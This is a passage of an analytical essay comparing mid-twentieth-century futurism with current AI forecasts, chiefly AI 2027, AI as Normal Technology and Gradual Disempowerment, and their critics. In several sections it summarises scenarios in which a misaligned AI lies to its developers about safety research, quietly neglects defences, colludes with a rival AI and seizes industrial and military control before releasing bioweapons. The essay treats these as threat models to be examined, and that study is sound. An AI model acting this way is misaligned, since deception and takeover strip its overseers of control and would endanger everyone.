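Cole, Freeman and colleagues (1973) at the University of Sussex made a more technical attack on the same target in *Models of doom*, published in Britain as *Thinking about the future*. They examined the MIT model one part at a time, from natural resources to pollution. Christopher Freeman titled his chapter "Malthus with a computer". He and his co-editor Marie Jahoda returned to the wider argument in *World futures: The Great Debate* (1978). *The global futures debate 1965-1976* (1978), a survey of the whole field, finds that its forecasters all expected growth to stop eventually but disagreed about what kind of stable world would be desirable.

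Kahn also had admirers, including the libertarian reviewer in Reason's *Doomsday Criers & Technocrats*, who preferred him because pessimism gives officials a reason to plan everything. Jungk had nearly the opposite worry, that confident forecasters served the powerful.

The same review quotes an interview in which Kahn blamed the energy shortage on mismanagement. Natural gas sold for twenty cents per thousand cubic feet when he thought it should have cost a dollar, so everybody burned gas instead of oil or coal. Kahn therefore knew that bad institutions can cause a shortage of a plentiful fuel. Predicting that scarcity will pass thus means predicting what governments will do as well as how technology will develop, and governments can repeat a mistake at any time. In the interview he also warned that dangerous weapons were becoming easier to buy and that the risk of a serious war was rising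 again.

### From code to armies in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues share two of Hudson's three expectations, that companies will invent the technology and that people will quickly put it to use. They don't promise the third, that it will do people good. In the scenario, the benefits depend on whether the AIs are aligned and on who controls them. Kokotajlo told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI companies are, unfortunately, "lurching towards" the world it describes.

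The sequence starts with coding. In the scenario's mid-2025 chapter, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe companies that advertise AI agents as personal assistants but struggle to win many users. Out of public view, specialised agents are already transforming programming and research. They therefore expected from the beginning that general use would spread slowly. OpenBrain needs data centres and electricity to automate its programming, but only its employees have to change how they work.

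Faster programming then has to produce better AI. Researchers need chips to run experiments and train each new model, so a physical limit applies even inside the laboratory. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to allow for the training that a software improvement requires before it takes effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. The work still needs very few people's consent at this stage, since only OpenBrain's leaders and a few officials could stop it.

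In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and the AIs turn to industry in 2028. As Lifland explained on AXRP, robots build more robots, which then build even more. This requires metal, power, land and factories that human workers have to convert first, as well as owners who will sell and governments that will allow the construction. A company can't obtain these just by changing how it works.

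Giving AIs military power requires the most consent, because generals and heads of government have to let AIs run things they have always run themselves. In Lifland's account, they agree out of fear. A country that rejected both AI control and the industrial build-up would lose to one that accepted them, so leaders hand over control until the humans who still formally approve decisions have little real say. This explains why governments might agree quickly, but it assumes the AIs are already good enough that refusing would mean defeat.

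### *AI as Normal Technology* and the reply

The fullest case that AI will take effect slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide the process into four parts. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows. They expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity.

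Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam with electric motors. The benefits came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, reorganised the work and trained people differently. Electricity's effect did not appear in the productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will need similar changes, and that organisations will have to find many of them by trial and error because much of what their staff know is not written down.

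Caution slows the adoption of technology further where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. A self-driving car can't learn by practising against itself for a few hours, as a chess program can, because each round of learning puts people at risk. Developing the cars therefore took more than twenty years.

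Kokotajlo's group replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users and hardly at all on the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. A language model is general enough that people can consult it much as they would a junior colleague. The group attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to how much data today's AI needs, which it thinks could change, and points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

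These replies vary in strength. The figure for doctors counts anyone who has used ChatGPT, however rarely, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained the problem with such figures. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Teenage drivers are good evidence that learning to drive need not take twenty years of practice. But they start with some sixteen years' experience of the world, and they can practise on public roads only because the law lets them.

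The group's better argument is that its scenario relies on three users: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and already use their latest models. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year before the equivalent event in *AI 2027*. A contract shows that an army wants AI, but not how much it has delegated to it. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry presents more barriers, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories. It thinks superintelligent AI would help overcome them, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

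The later stages therefore depend on the earlier ones. If automated research produces superintelligence, comparisons with electric motors may be a poor guide to how long factories take. If it produces something very capable but short of superintelligence, nobody will have a special means of shortening bureaucratic delays, and the electric motor becomes a good comparison again. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by the two groups, the AI Futures Project expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time that AIs automate AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year improvement.

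Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the speed of research inside a company matters little. *AI 2027* takes the opposite view. Its misaligned system has already lied to the researchers who rely on it by the time anyone outside OpenBrain learns of it. Statistics on how many firms use AI can't settle this disagreement.

### How fast capability and use have grown since 2025

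In July 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had run at about 75 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and the August update by Lifland and colleagues gives a range of 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario, published in April 2025, has an AI outperforming human programmers about 24 months later. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, that milestone would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. The 70 to 90 per cent range would put it between June 2027 and February 2028. This is a small delay so far for such a bold forecast, but the group is assessing its own work and the strangest events in the scenario are still to come.

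The group also forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The group's simplest method starts from how much AI already speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that programmers now work at 2 times their speed without AI, that the target is 20 times, and that the gain (the multiple minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in May 2028.

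The inputs are unreliable. Staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated their own speed at 1.25 times normal in one survey and 4 times normal in another seven months later. The research organisation METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although it thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029, and a doubling time of ten months instead of five moves it to early 2030.

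With other methods taken into account, Kokotajlo's overall median is November 2027, Halstead's is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030. All three forecasts assume companies move as fast as the technology allows, so they leave out any delay from laws, voluntary pauses or social resistance to AI.

Ordinary firms have moved more slowly. According to Census Bureau data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026, and firms expected the share to reach 22 per cent within six months. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) gives about that figure for July. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50 per cent in early 2031. Growth may be faster than this, since adoption often speeds up in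 the middle. Large firms are also far ahead of small ones, and in information, professional services and finance, between 50 and 60 per cent of the very largest already use AI. But 57 per cent of the firms that use AI do so in three functions or fewer.

Similarly, more individuals have tried AI than rely on it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 per cent of people used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about 15 per cent of people, used it every day.

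Economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity across whole economies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable gains in narrow tasks but calls the wider evidence "early and mixed". In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first saw no effect in the aggregate statistics, but changed his assessment in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. He thinks the revised data show signs of gains from AI, but says the question is not settled.

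These figures are a serious problem for anyone who expects AI to transform ordinary work within a year or two. They don't refute *AI 2027*, because its intelligence explosion needs only one company, OpenBrain, to use AI intensively. OpenBrain could automate its research even if 80 per cent of firms had never used AI. Wider use matters to OpenBrain mainly because customers' payments, and investors' hopes of more, help it buy chips. A collapse in demand could slow the research, but we can't infer much about whether that will happen from modest growth in the number of firms using AI.

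A study of programmers is more relevant, because writing software is a large part of AI research. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Something similar could happen inside an AI company. Suppose programming takes up 40 per cent of the time in a research project, and AI makes it 20 times faster while nothing else changes. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 20 = 0.62 of the original time, so research goes only 1.6 times faster. In *AI 2027* the multiplier reaches 4 with AIs that outperform human programmers. If only programming sped up, a multiplier of 4 would require it to have filled three quarters of the project, even if it now took no time. This example understates the gain, since AI can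 also help to choose and interpret experiments, and researchers who could get code quickly would try things they now skip. Still, the share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster its research is going.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call it strange that some readers moved towards their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They argue that one product provides little evidence about a process that takes decades.

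### Whether everyone else's defences stand still

In *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts fast progress for the sake of argument but objects that the scenario applies it to only one side. He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet even in the race ending, the scenario's own chart has AI curing cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

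In the race ending, the AI releases biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Vitalik estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. Somebody with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to about one or fewer, and the outbreak would die out. But his full range for the combined cut is 10 to 20, and at the lower end measles would still spread. An engineered disease could also be more contagious than measles.

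He thinks an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking. He doesn't claim that humans would win such a war easily. He says deterrence would work only if local authorities control their own security, the leading AI can't hack every defence at once, and it doesn't persuade people that they need no protection. He therefore wants many actors to have capable AI, and thinks a single dominant project would be dangerous even if its owners meant well.

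Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that by this point in the story nobody has a trustworthy AI to build the defences. OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment. Its AIs use their lead to buy up, outcompete or obstruct any rival, and quietly neglect whatever would stop them. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned AI, but he expected that making an AI safe would set a company back more than three months.

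Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, doubted that the neglect would go unnoticed, because OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defences and compare them with the AI's list. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies already fail to do many things outside experts would recommend, and that people disagree about whether this is sinister or just a difference of opinion.

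Davidson also pointed out that a rival six months behind might be close enough, given how long it takes to build things. The scenario's dates support him. Superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, but the attack comes in mid-2030 because, as Lifland told AXRP, the AIs want to be sure they can survive without people. A project six months behind would therefore have about two years to use its own superintelligence for defence. This helps only if that AI is on humanity's side, and in the race ending China's AI is also misaligned and makes a deal with the American one.

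Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, whose authors were under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He also agreed that slower progress would leave more room for defensive technology. His explanation of why nobody builds the defences relies on a misaligned AI that people already trust, so it applies only from about 2028 and doesn't explain why defences stay the same before then.

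A city could install ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps now, without any further advance in AI. But installing them depends on budgets, building owners and public interest, so they may spread as slowly as electric motors did. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made this objection in the same discussion, noting that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in defences against the next disaster.

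## Whether social and cultural change is left out

Critics complained that Hudson treated what people fear, want and vote for as background, though these partly determine, for example, whether a city installs air filters. Taken literally, the complaint is wrong, because Kahn and Wiener put culture first among their thirteen long-run trends and Kahn lectured on it enthusiastically. A better version of the complaint is that in Hudson's forecasts, culture changes along with wealth and technology but hardly ever changes them in return.

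### Kahn on art, work and hippies

Kahn and Wiener borrowed their cultural vocabulary from Sorokin, and in Daedalus they explained it mainly through art. Art is religious and symbolic in an "ideational" culture, heroic and uplifting in an "idealistic" one, and worldly, realistic and amusing in a "sensate" one. Late in a sensate period, artists turn to protest, novelty and shock. Kahn and Wiener thought the West was clearly sensate and was possibly entering this late stage.

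Sorokin expected the sensate trend to reverse. *Critic of the Sensate Culture* quotes him on the end of "a brilliant six-hundred-year-long Sensate day", to be followed by an ideational or idealistic culture. Kahn and Wiener used his categories as metaphors and dropped most of this theory. They kept one part of it, remarking that the drift towards late sensate culture must stabilise or reverse "if the system is not to be profoundly modified". They thus claimed that culture can change everything else. Yet in their surprise-free projection the sensate trend continues for thirty-three years and the economy keeps growing.

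In his Tufts lecture, Kahn asked whether the rest of a culture follows its fine arts, and whether art causes social change or is only a symptom of it. He thought many examples supported the first idea but did not prove it, and he left the second question open. He also listed the things that tie people to reality, including earning a living, national defence, religion and the wish to achieve something. He expected most of them to lose their hold in rich countries within about thirty years.

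He used hippies as his example. By his figures, a hippy could live on about $500 a year and earn at least that much in a month of night work at the post office. He did not expect hippies to take over, because a movement that rejects organisation leaves no organisation behind. He guessed that Americans would instead revive the ideal of the gentleman, who masters many difficult but useless skills.

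The book was gloomier. Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow* quotes its warning of "a great increase in selfishness" and a decline of interest in government and society. *The future between leisure and alienation*, a Brazilian journal article, finds that Kahn and Wiener described several versions of postindustrial life, some good and some bad. They considered how affluence might change people, but said much less about how those changes would then affect the economy, the government or the pace of invention.

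### Whether the future is already here

Daniel Bell gave the Commission on the Year 2000 its premise, that the future "begins in the present". Decisions about roads, new towns and university courses commit a society for decades, much as nineteenth-century street grids shaped twentieth-century cities. Bell called the social future relatively easy to predict because he expected the main problems of 1967 to last until the end of the century. Time's essay *The Futurists* argued instead that social and political changes are far harder to forecast than technical ones. It also reported that some futurists, such as Buckminster Fuller, expected politics to fade away once everyone had plenty.

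In *The Year 2000 and All That* (1968), the sociologist Robert Nisbet attacked the idea that the future already exists in the present. He had counted at least four books on the year 2000 in twelve months and mocked what he called the "historical-prediction business". He argued that the changes worth knowing about come from chance events, geniuses, maniacs and prophets, which cannot be predicted from trends. He was writing about the year-2000 literature as a whole, including Bell's Commission, rather than Hudson in particular.

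The Commission's discussions contain an example that supports Nisbet's argument. One member, Roger Revelle, recalled a 1935 forecast that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. It already had 190 million by 1965. The forecaster had warned that his figure assumed the low birth rates of the 1930s would continue, but everybody ignored the warning. He could count the Americans already born, but he could not know how many children couples would decide to have after a depression and a war, and those decisions made the forecast wrong.

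But Nisbet's argument doesn't rule out social forecasting altogether. Fred Iklé, another contributor, had reread *Recent Social Trends*, a government-sponsored survey from the early 1930s, and found its projections very similar to the Commission's own. The only subject he found missing was adolescents and beatniks. Bell was therefore right that many problems last for a generation. But that omission mattered, because by 1968 young people were disrupting universities in several countries, and a list of lasting problems contained no sign of it.

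### Workers, women, campaigners and believers

The New York Review of Books published a long review of the Commission's first report in September 1968. The reviewer was astonished that so many essays on the forces shaping the future never mentioned that the society they described was capitalist. The essays left out whether American companies would keep investing their profits abroad. They covered planning and markets, but not how a market also protects an existing distribution of income and so may work against public goals.

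The reviewer's best point was that growth might make people comfortable enough to refuse dull jobs. Capitalism had always relied on a large number of people without property who had to take whatever work was on offer. Kahn and Wiener projected incomes of $16,000 to $64,000 for a family with two children, so society might have to find some other way of filling those jobs.

Changing attitudes to work could have a large effect on growth forecasts. In Kahn and Wiener's high projection, American output per head rises from $3,560 in 1965 to about $15,000 in 2000, or 4.2 per cent a year. According to Time, they also expected a four-day week. If everybody works a fifth less, output per hour has to grow by 4.9 per cent a year to reach the same total. If a further tenth of the workforce stops working, like Kahn's hippies, the required rate is 5.2 per cent. A forecaster who expects people to lose interest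 in work therefore has to explain where the extra output per hour will come from.

Neither Hudson nor the reviewer discussed the growing share of women who worked. The share of American women in the labour force rose from about 39 per cent in 1965 to about 60 per cent in 2000, so the proportion of adults who were working grew rather than shrank. Kahn and Wiener's Daedalus paper lists cheap birth control and automated housekeeping among its likely innovations, and both could help women to take jobs, but it does not mention a women's movement. Bell's essay in the same issue reports a speech in which Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, assumed that women would still be housewives in 2000 and told a women's political club that they would probably have robot maids.

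The Commission did not ignore the subject entirely, since Margaret Mead wrote for it on how societies divide roles over the life cycle. The rise in women's employment was partly an effect of technology and affluence, but campaigns for equal treatment at work also contributed to it, and it in turn raised family incomes and the supply of labour. A projection that shows culture only as a result leaves out both the influence of those campaigns and the economic effects of women's employment.

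Kahn and Wiener also failed to foresee an environmental movement that could help to stop an aircraft. They expected some of their hundred innovations to be controversial, including nuclear power, weather control and rising carbon dioxide. But they counted "giant supersonic jets" as plain progress, along with new techniques for improving the environment, which they treated as something for engineers to invent. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, after campaigners had attacked its noise and pollution and economists had attacked its cost.

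Kahn and Wiener came close to an important insight about religion when they observed that the intellectuals who filled America's serious journals were secular, while the public was more religious. Somebody could have built a scenario in which the religious majority organised against the secular elite, but the surprise-free projection excluded new mass movements by definition. For the period after 2000, Kahn and Wiener expected irrational movements in industrialising countries to be disruptive but "geographically confined". Iran's revolution of 1979 brought religious leaders to power in a country that was modernising fast, and it helped drive up the price of oil worldwide. Conservative Christians became an organised force in American politics at about the same time.

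Kahn told a story about why experts miss such things. He knew the head of an engineering firm who had twice pulled his staff out of a Middle Eastern country just before a revolution and had never given a false alarm. When Kahn asked how, the man said everybody had known a revolution was coming except the government, the American embassy and the academics. Kahn meant this as a joke at his hosts' expense, but it applies equally well to the Hudson Institute, which forecast the spread of secular culture from charts and books.

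Alastair Buchan, a professor of international relations at Oxford, made the charge against Hudson most directly. In his October 1972 Spectator review of *Things to Come*, by Kahn and Bruce-Briggs, he wrote that they discussed political, economic, social and scientific developments, but that "no attempt is made to analyse the interaction" between them. Five years earlier, Kahn and Wiener had named such interactions as one of the main things a scenario could show.

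Buchan praised the book's analysis of American populism, but Kahn and Bruce-Briggs judged one social movement better than he did. They had suggested that the Scots and Welsh might revolt against England's poor economic record. Buchan called this impossible because, he said, the Scots and Welsh lived on English subsidies. Two years later the Scottish National Party won 30 per cent of the vote in Scotland.

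### Voters and protesters in the AI scenarios

*AI 2027* includes public reaction to AI. In late 2026, when AI has begun to take programmers' jobs, 10,000 people march against it in Washington. After the leak in October 2027, a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem and Congress issues subpoenas. The one lasting result is the joint oversight committee that takes the decisive vote. Officials settle for it after talking of replacing OpenBrain's leaders or nationalising the company.

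The outcry therefore affects who votes, but it can't explain how they vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings that share everything up to the vote, including the march, the leak and the subpoenas. The committee stops in one ending and carries on in the other only because a few insiders judge differently. Organised labour decides nothing in either ending. Americans elect a president in the slowdown ending, but by November 2028 superintelligence already exists, and the vice president wins easily.

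Elections matter more in *AI 2040*. During the 2028 campaign, both presidential candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas" about AI because people keep asking what they will do. Voters therefore help make a deal with China politically possible. Tóth Csaba, the reader who doubted that politicians connect AI with China, quoted this line under the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues and argued that they had not followed it far enough. If candidates compete to sound bold about unpopular companies, he wrote, one of them will propose taking them over. He argued that the government has the legal powers to do this and that a country that once banned alcohol is capable of drastic measures. He also doubted that a president who feared superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would leave it in private hands.

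Tóth gave no polling figures, and hostility to technology companies may not turn into votes for nationalisation. But he used the group's own method of asking what happens next, and his answer would change Plan A a good deal. In the published plan, private companies run the AIs, and the two governments monitor the companies and each other. After nationalisation, the American government would both own and inspect the AIs, and Chinese inspectors might be the only outsiders still entitled to inspect them.

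### When institutions are the danger

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) puts social institutions at the centre of a catastrophe in which no AI has to seize power. Jedlička summarises this account in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) in order to criticise it. In that summary, AI systems become better than human experts in one field after another, and firms replace their workers and then their decision-makers. AI-generated material floods the culture and may exploit human weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient, AI-run bureaucracy in which citizens have almost no part. Each institution keeps working but gradually stops serving people.

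The mechanism is easiest to see in public finance. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike that halves the country's wages costs it 30 per cent of its revenue. If automation later cuts the share from wages to 10 per cent, an equally severe strike costs it only 5 per cent. Workers would then have less power to get a hearing at a time when they have more to complain about.

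Plan A in *AI 2040* has a version of this problem. Its citizen's dividend avoids the difficulty the New York reviewer raised about dull jobs, since AIs and robots can do them. But fees on computing power and robots fund the dividend, so the government would support its citizens instead of depending on their work. Voting would then be almost their only leverage over it. The plan keeps elected leaders in charge of day-to-day policy, and its success depends on elections still constraining the government once it no longer needs citizens' work.

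Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that scenarios of gradual disempowerment are unlikely because hardly anybody in them fights back. In the accounts he examines, by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, every feedback loop makes the danger worse. Real societies also have negative feedback, in which harm provokes a response that reduces it. (Paul Ylvisaker had made a related point to Bell's Commission in 1965, when he noticed that its members took accelerating change for granted and asked whether it might slow down.) Jedlička proposes five kinds of social mechanism that could redirect the path of AI:

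- **Interpretive and performative dynamics.** People act on what they believe about AI, and a belief can help to make itself true, as when a false rumour that a bank is failing causes a run that ruins it.
- **Mobilisation and countermobilisation.** Shared beliefs turn into organised action, and opponents organise in reply. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost jobs or autonomy.
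- **Path dependence and lock-in.** Early choices become hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled the width of railway track, and the decision to publish a model's weights or keep them private may last in a similar way.
- **Cross-regime divergence and multi-speed diffusion.** The United States, the European Union and China have different institutions, so AI spreads at different speeds and meets different limits in each.
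- **Social-psychological mechanisms.** Some people become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others show "reactance", the urge to recover a freedom that they think somebody is taking away.

These mechanisms can operate before very powerful AI exists. Jedlička therefore distinguishes the technological singularity, a threshold in AI development, from what he calls the social singularity. The social singularity is a sudden break in how society behaves, which people bring about because they expect or imagine that the threshold is near. Their response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, so ordinary protest doesn't qualify. This could speed up AI development or slow it down.

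His criticism is a useful correction, but it proves less than he suggests. He acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt and expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. To answer them, he would have to show that resistance will come before such forces exist or that it can defeat them. He also concedes that the disempowerment scenarios might hold for a long time before an upheaval interrupts them, and that his mechanisms may take years or decades.

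The historical evidence for his view is mixed. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, but the power loom spread anyway. The Swing rioters, farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, had more success. Hobsbawm and Rudé, the historians whom Jedlička cites on the riots, concluded that the machines did not come back on the old scale. So people often resist a new technology and sometimes delay it, but their resistance is weak evidence of who will win.

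Jedlička's criticism is directed at the gradual scenarios, and he finds *AI 2027* more realistic in one respect, because it shows rival countries moving at different speeds. But most of his five mechanisms are weak in it. The misaligned AIs do exploit an interpretation, the fear of China, but nobody in the story organises a movement that changes what OpenBrain does.

### A letter, a grid and some state laws

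Events since *AI 2027* was published provide a partial test of it. In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *AI 2027* has a leak and a worried safety team, but no collective action by staff on that scale. One reason is secrecy, since only 200 employees belong to OpenBrain's inner circle in 2027. Another is that employees have lost most of their bargaining power. An AI company in 2026 would struggle if a thousand of its researchers and engineers resigned, but OpenBrain in late 2027 would barely be affected, because its AIs do most of the research. The argument about strikes therefore applies within a single firm too, and it suggests that employees who want to influence the outcome have to act early.

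A letter of this kind is also hard to foresee, for a reason the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978, in work that Jedlička cites. Suppose each of a hundred employees will sign only after a certain number of colleagues have signed. This threshold is 0 for the first employee, 1 for the second, 2 for the third, and so on up to 99. The first employee signs, then the second, and eventually all hundred. If the second employee's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would sign, because nobody would have a threshold of 1. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference no survey of opinion would pick up. A scenario writer who follows average opinion can therefore easily miss a mass protest, or predict one that never starts.

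In 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, which affects AI through its electricity supply and which people can support without having any view about superintelligence. Suppose that Texas would have hosted a fifth of a year's new computing power, that the pause lasts a year and that nobody builds elsewhere. In *AI 2027* the stock of computing power doubles in about a year, so it would grow from 1 to 1.8 instead of 2 and reach the planned level about eight weeks late. That delay would not matter to a forecast for the decade, but DeepCent is only about two months behind OpenBrain when the committee votes, so a delay that affected OpenBrain but not China could use up most of OpenBrain's lead.

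The numbers are invented, and companies would move some of the projects to other states or build their own power stations. OpenBrain might also continue its research by giving fewer chips to customers. Still, the example shows how an official with no interest in the race could alter it, and *AI 2027* includes no such official.

New state laws bear more directly on the scenario's premise that there is essentially no meaningful regulation. In September 2025, less than six months after the scenario appeared, California's governor signed SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed. The law requires the largest developers, among other things, to tell the state within 15 days if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's governor signed a law on the same subject, the RAISE Act, that December.

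OpenBrain's researchers discover that an AI has lied about safety research, which is almost exactly what California's rule describes. Under this law, state officials should have heard about it within about two weeks, without a leak. They might have achieved little, because the company initially decides whether an incident qualifies, the reports are confidential, and California can't order a pause.

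None of these events is clearly a social singularity. The Texas pause isn't one, at least if its purpose was to protect the grid. The letter expresses an expectation about AI, but signatures alone don't redirect anything. The state laws do change how people govern AI, and legislators passed them in anticipation of dangers that have mostly not occurred yet. They might meet Jedlička's definition if it is read literally, but a rule about filing reports is hardly a break in social history, which suggests that the definition is too loose.

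### Whether anyone would have time to respond

The usual defence of *AI 2027*, made by Alexander, is that a fast enough intelligence explosion leaves no time for campaigns or laws. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives only about nine months after an AI that outperforms human programmers. Legislatures, courts and unions rarely settle anything important that quickly. If the explosion is that fast, leaving them out follows from the forecast and is not a blind spot.

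The defence is sensitive to dates, however. Americans hold federal elections every twenty-four months, so a nine-month period chosen at random has a 9 in 24 chance, or about 38 per cent, of containing one. The period in the scenario falls between the elections of 2026 and 2028. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the AI Futures Project's estimate of real progress so far, the nine months become twelve and run from about December 2027 to about December 2028, with the whole presidential campaign inside them. A fairly small delay would thus put voters in the middle of the explosion, in the position that *AI 2040* gives them. (The explosion might not slow down in proportion to the progress before it, in which case it could still be over before polling day.)

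Speed also limits some responses more than others. A constitutional amendment takes years, but a bank run takes days, and employees can walk out within a day. Fast responses may make matters worse. For example, a frightened government could respond to news of an intelligence explosion by taking over the leading company and developing AI even faster.

The defence is weakest where it assumes that society starts to respond only once the explosion begins. If people can act on what they expect, as Jedlička argues, they can start responding when they first take the prospect seriously, which may be years earlier. Keeping them interested is still difficult, because warnings that seem not to come true lose their force and movements that win modest rules often disband. The public in *AI 2027* has about two months between the leak and superintelligence, but the employees who signed in 2026 did not wait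 for a leak.

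## Whether it matters who writes the scenarios

Hudson's forecasters did not foresee that far more women would take paid jobs, or that religious movements would become a political force again. Critics argued that the forecasters were too alike to think of such things. That argument needs evidence of who the forecasters were and evidence that their similarity caused the omissions, and the evidence for the second is much weaker.

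### Counting the futurists

In *Women in Futures Studies and Women's Visions of the Futures* (1992), a lecture given in Korea, the political scientist Jim Dator compared six attempts to identify the leading futurists or the essential writings about the future. Four of the attempts produced lists of people.

| List | Who chose the names | People | Americans | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toffler, 1972 | The editor of an anthology, who wanted the best-known and most influential futurists | 23 | 12 | 1 |
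| Marien and Jennings, 1987 | Two editors, who invited 44 futurists and published 17 replies | 17 | 16, apparently | 3 |
| Coates and Jarratt, 1989 | Ten large American businesses, from a list of 125 names | 17 | 15 | 0 |
| Tough, 1990 | 58 respondents from futures studies, conferences and courses; these are the eight people they named most often | 8 | 5 | 4 |

All seventeen people in the 1989 book *What Futurists Believe* were white men, most of them middle-aged or older Americans. They listed about fifty thinkers who had influenced them. None were from outside the West, and only two were women, one of whom was listed by her husband.

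But Joseph Coates and Jennifer Jarratt had asked the businesses which futurists had something to say that was "relevant to the corporation", which is a narrower question than who was thinking well about the future. The result also depends on how many of the original 125 were women. A random draw of seventeen names would include no women about one time in six if 12 of the 125 were women, but only about one time in sixty if 25 were. So we can't tell from the final list whether the businesses passed women over or had very few to choose from.

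Allen Tough, at the University of Toronto, asked respondents who was contributing significant, fresh or profound ideas, and four of the eight people they named most often were women. Eight people are too few to support a percentage, and most of the 198 people named got a single vote, but the contrast with the 1989 book is still large. Toffler had made an effort to include other countries in his anthology, which also contains Kahn and Wiener's defence of scenarios, but he chose people for their fame. The only woman he included was Margaret Mead. A woman whose work newspapers and publishers had ignored would not have qualified, however good it was.

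Dator concluded that the results depended on who did the survey and from where. He then named dozens of women the lists had left out. Eleonora Masini, an Italian sociologist, had kept the World Futures Studies Federation going in its early years. Four women helped found a futures centre in Barcelona in 1973, under Franco's dictatorship. Dator thought he had probably missed many others because he was a man.

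The lists therefore measure reputation across the whole field, not the makeup of the Hudson Institute's staff. They are good evidence that publishers and businesses treated futurism as the work of American men, but much weaker evidence that only American men did it.

### A protest at the World Future Society

The World Future Society, a large American membership organisation, met in Washington on 2–5 June 1975, according to the library record for *The Next 25 years* (1975), a book the society produced for the meeting. The account of the first day comes from *1975* (2009), a web posting by a reporter who covered the meeting for New Times magazine.

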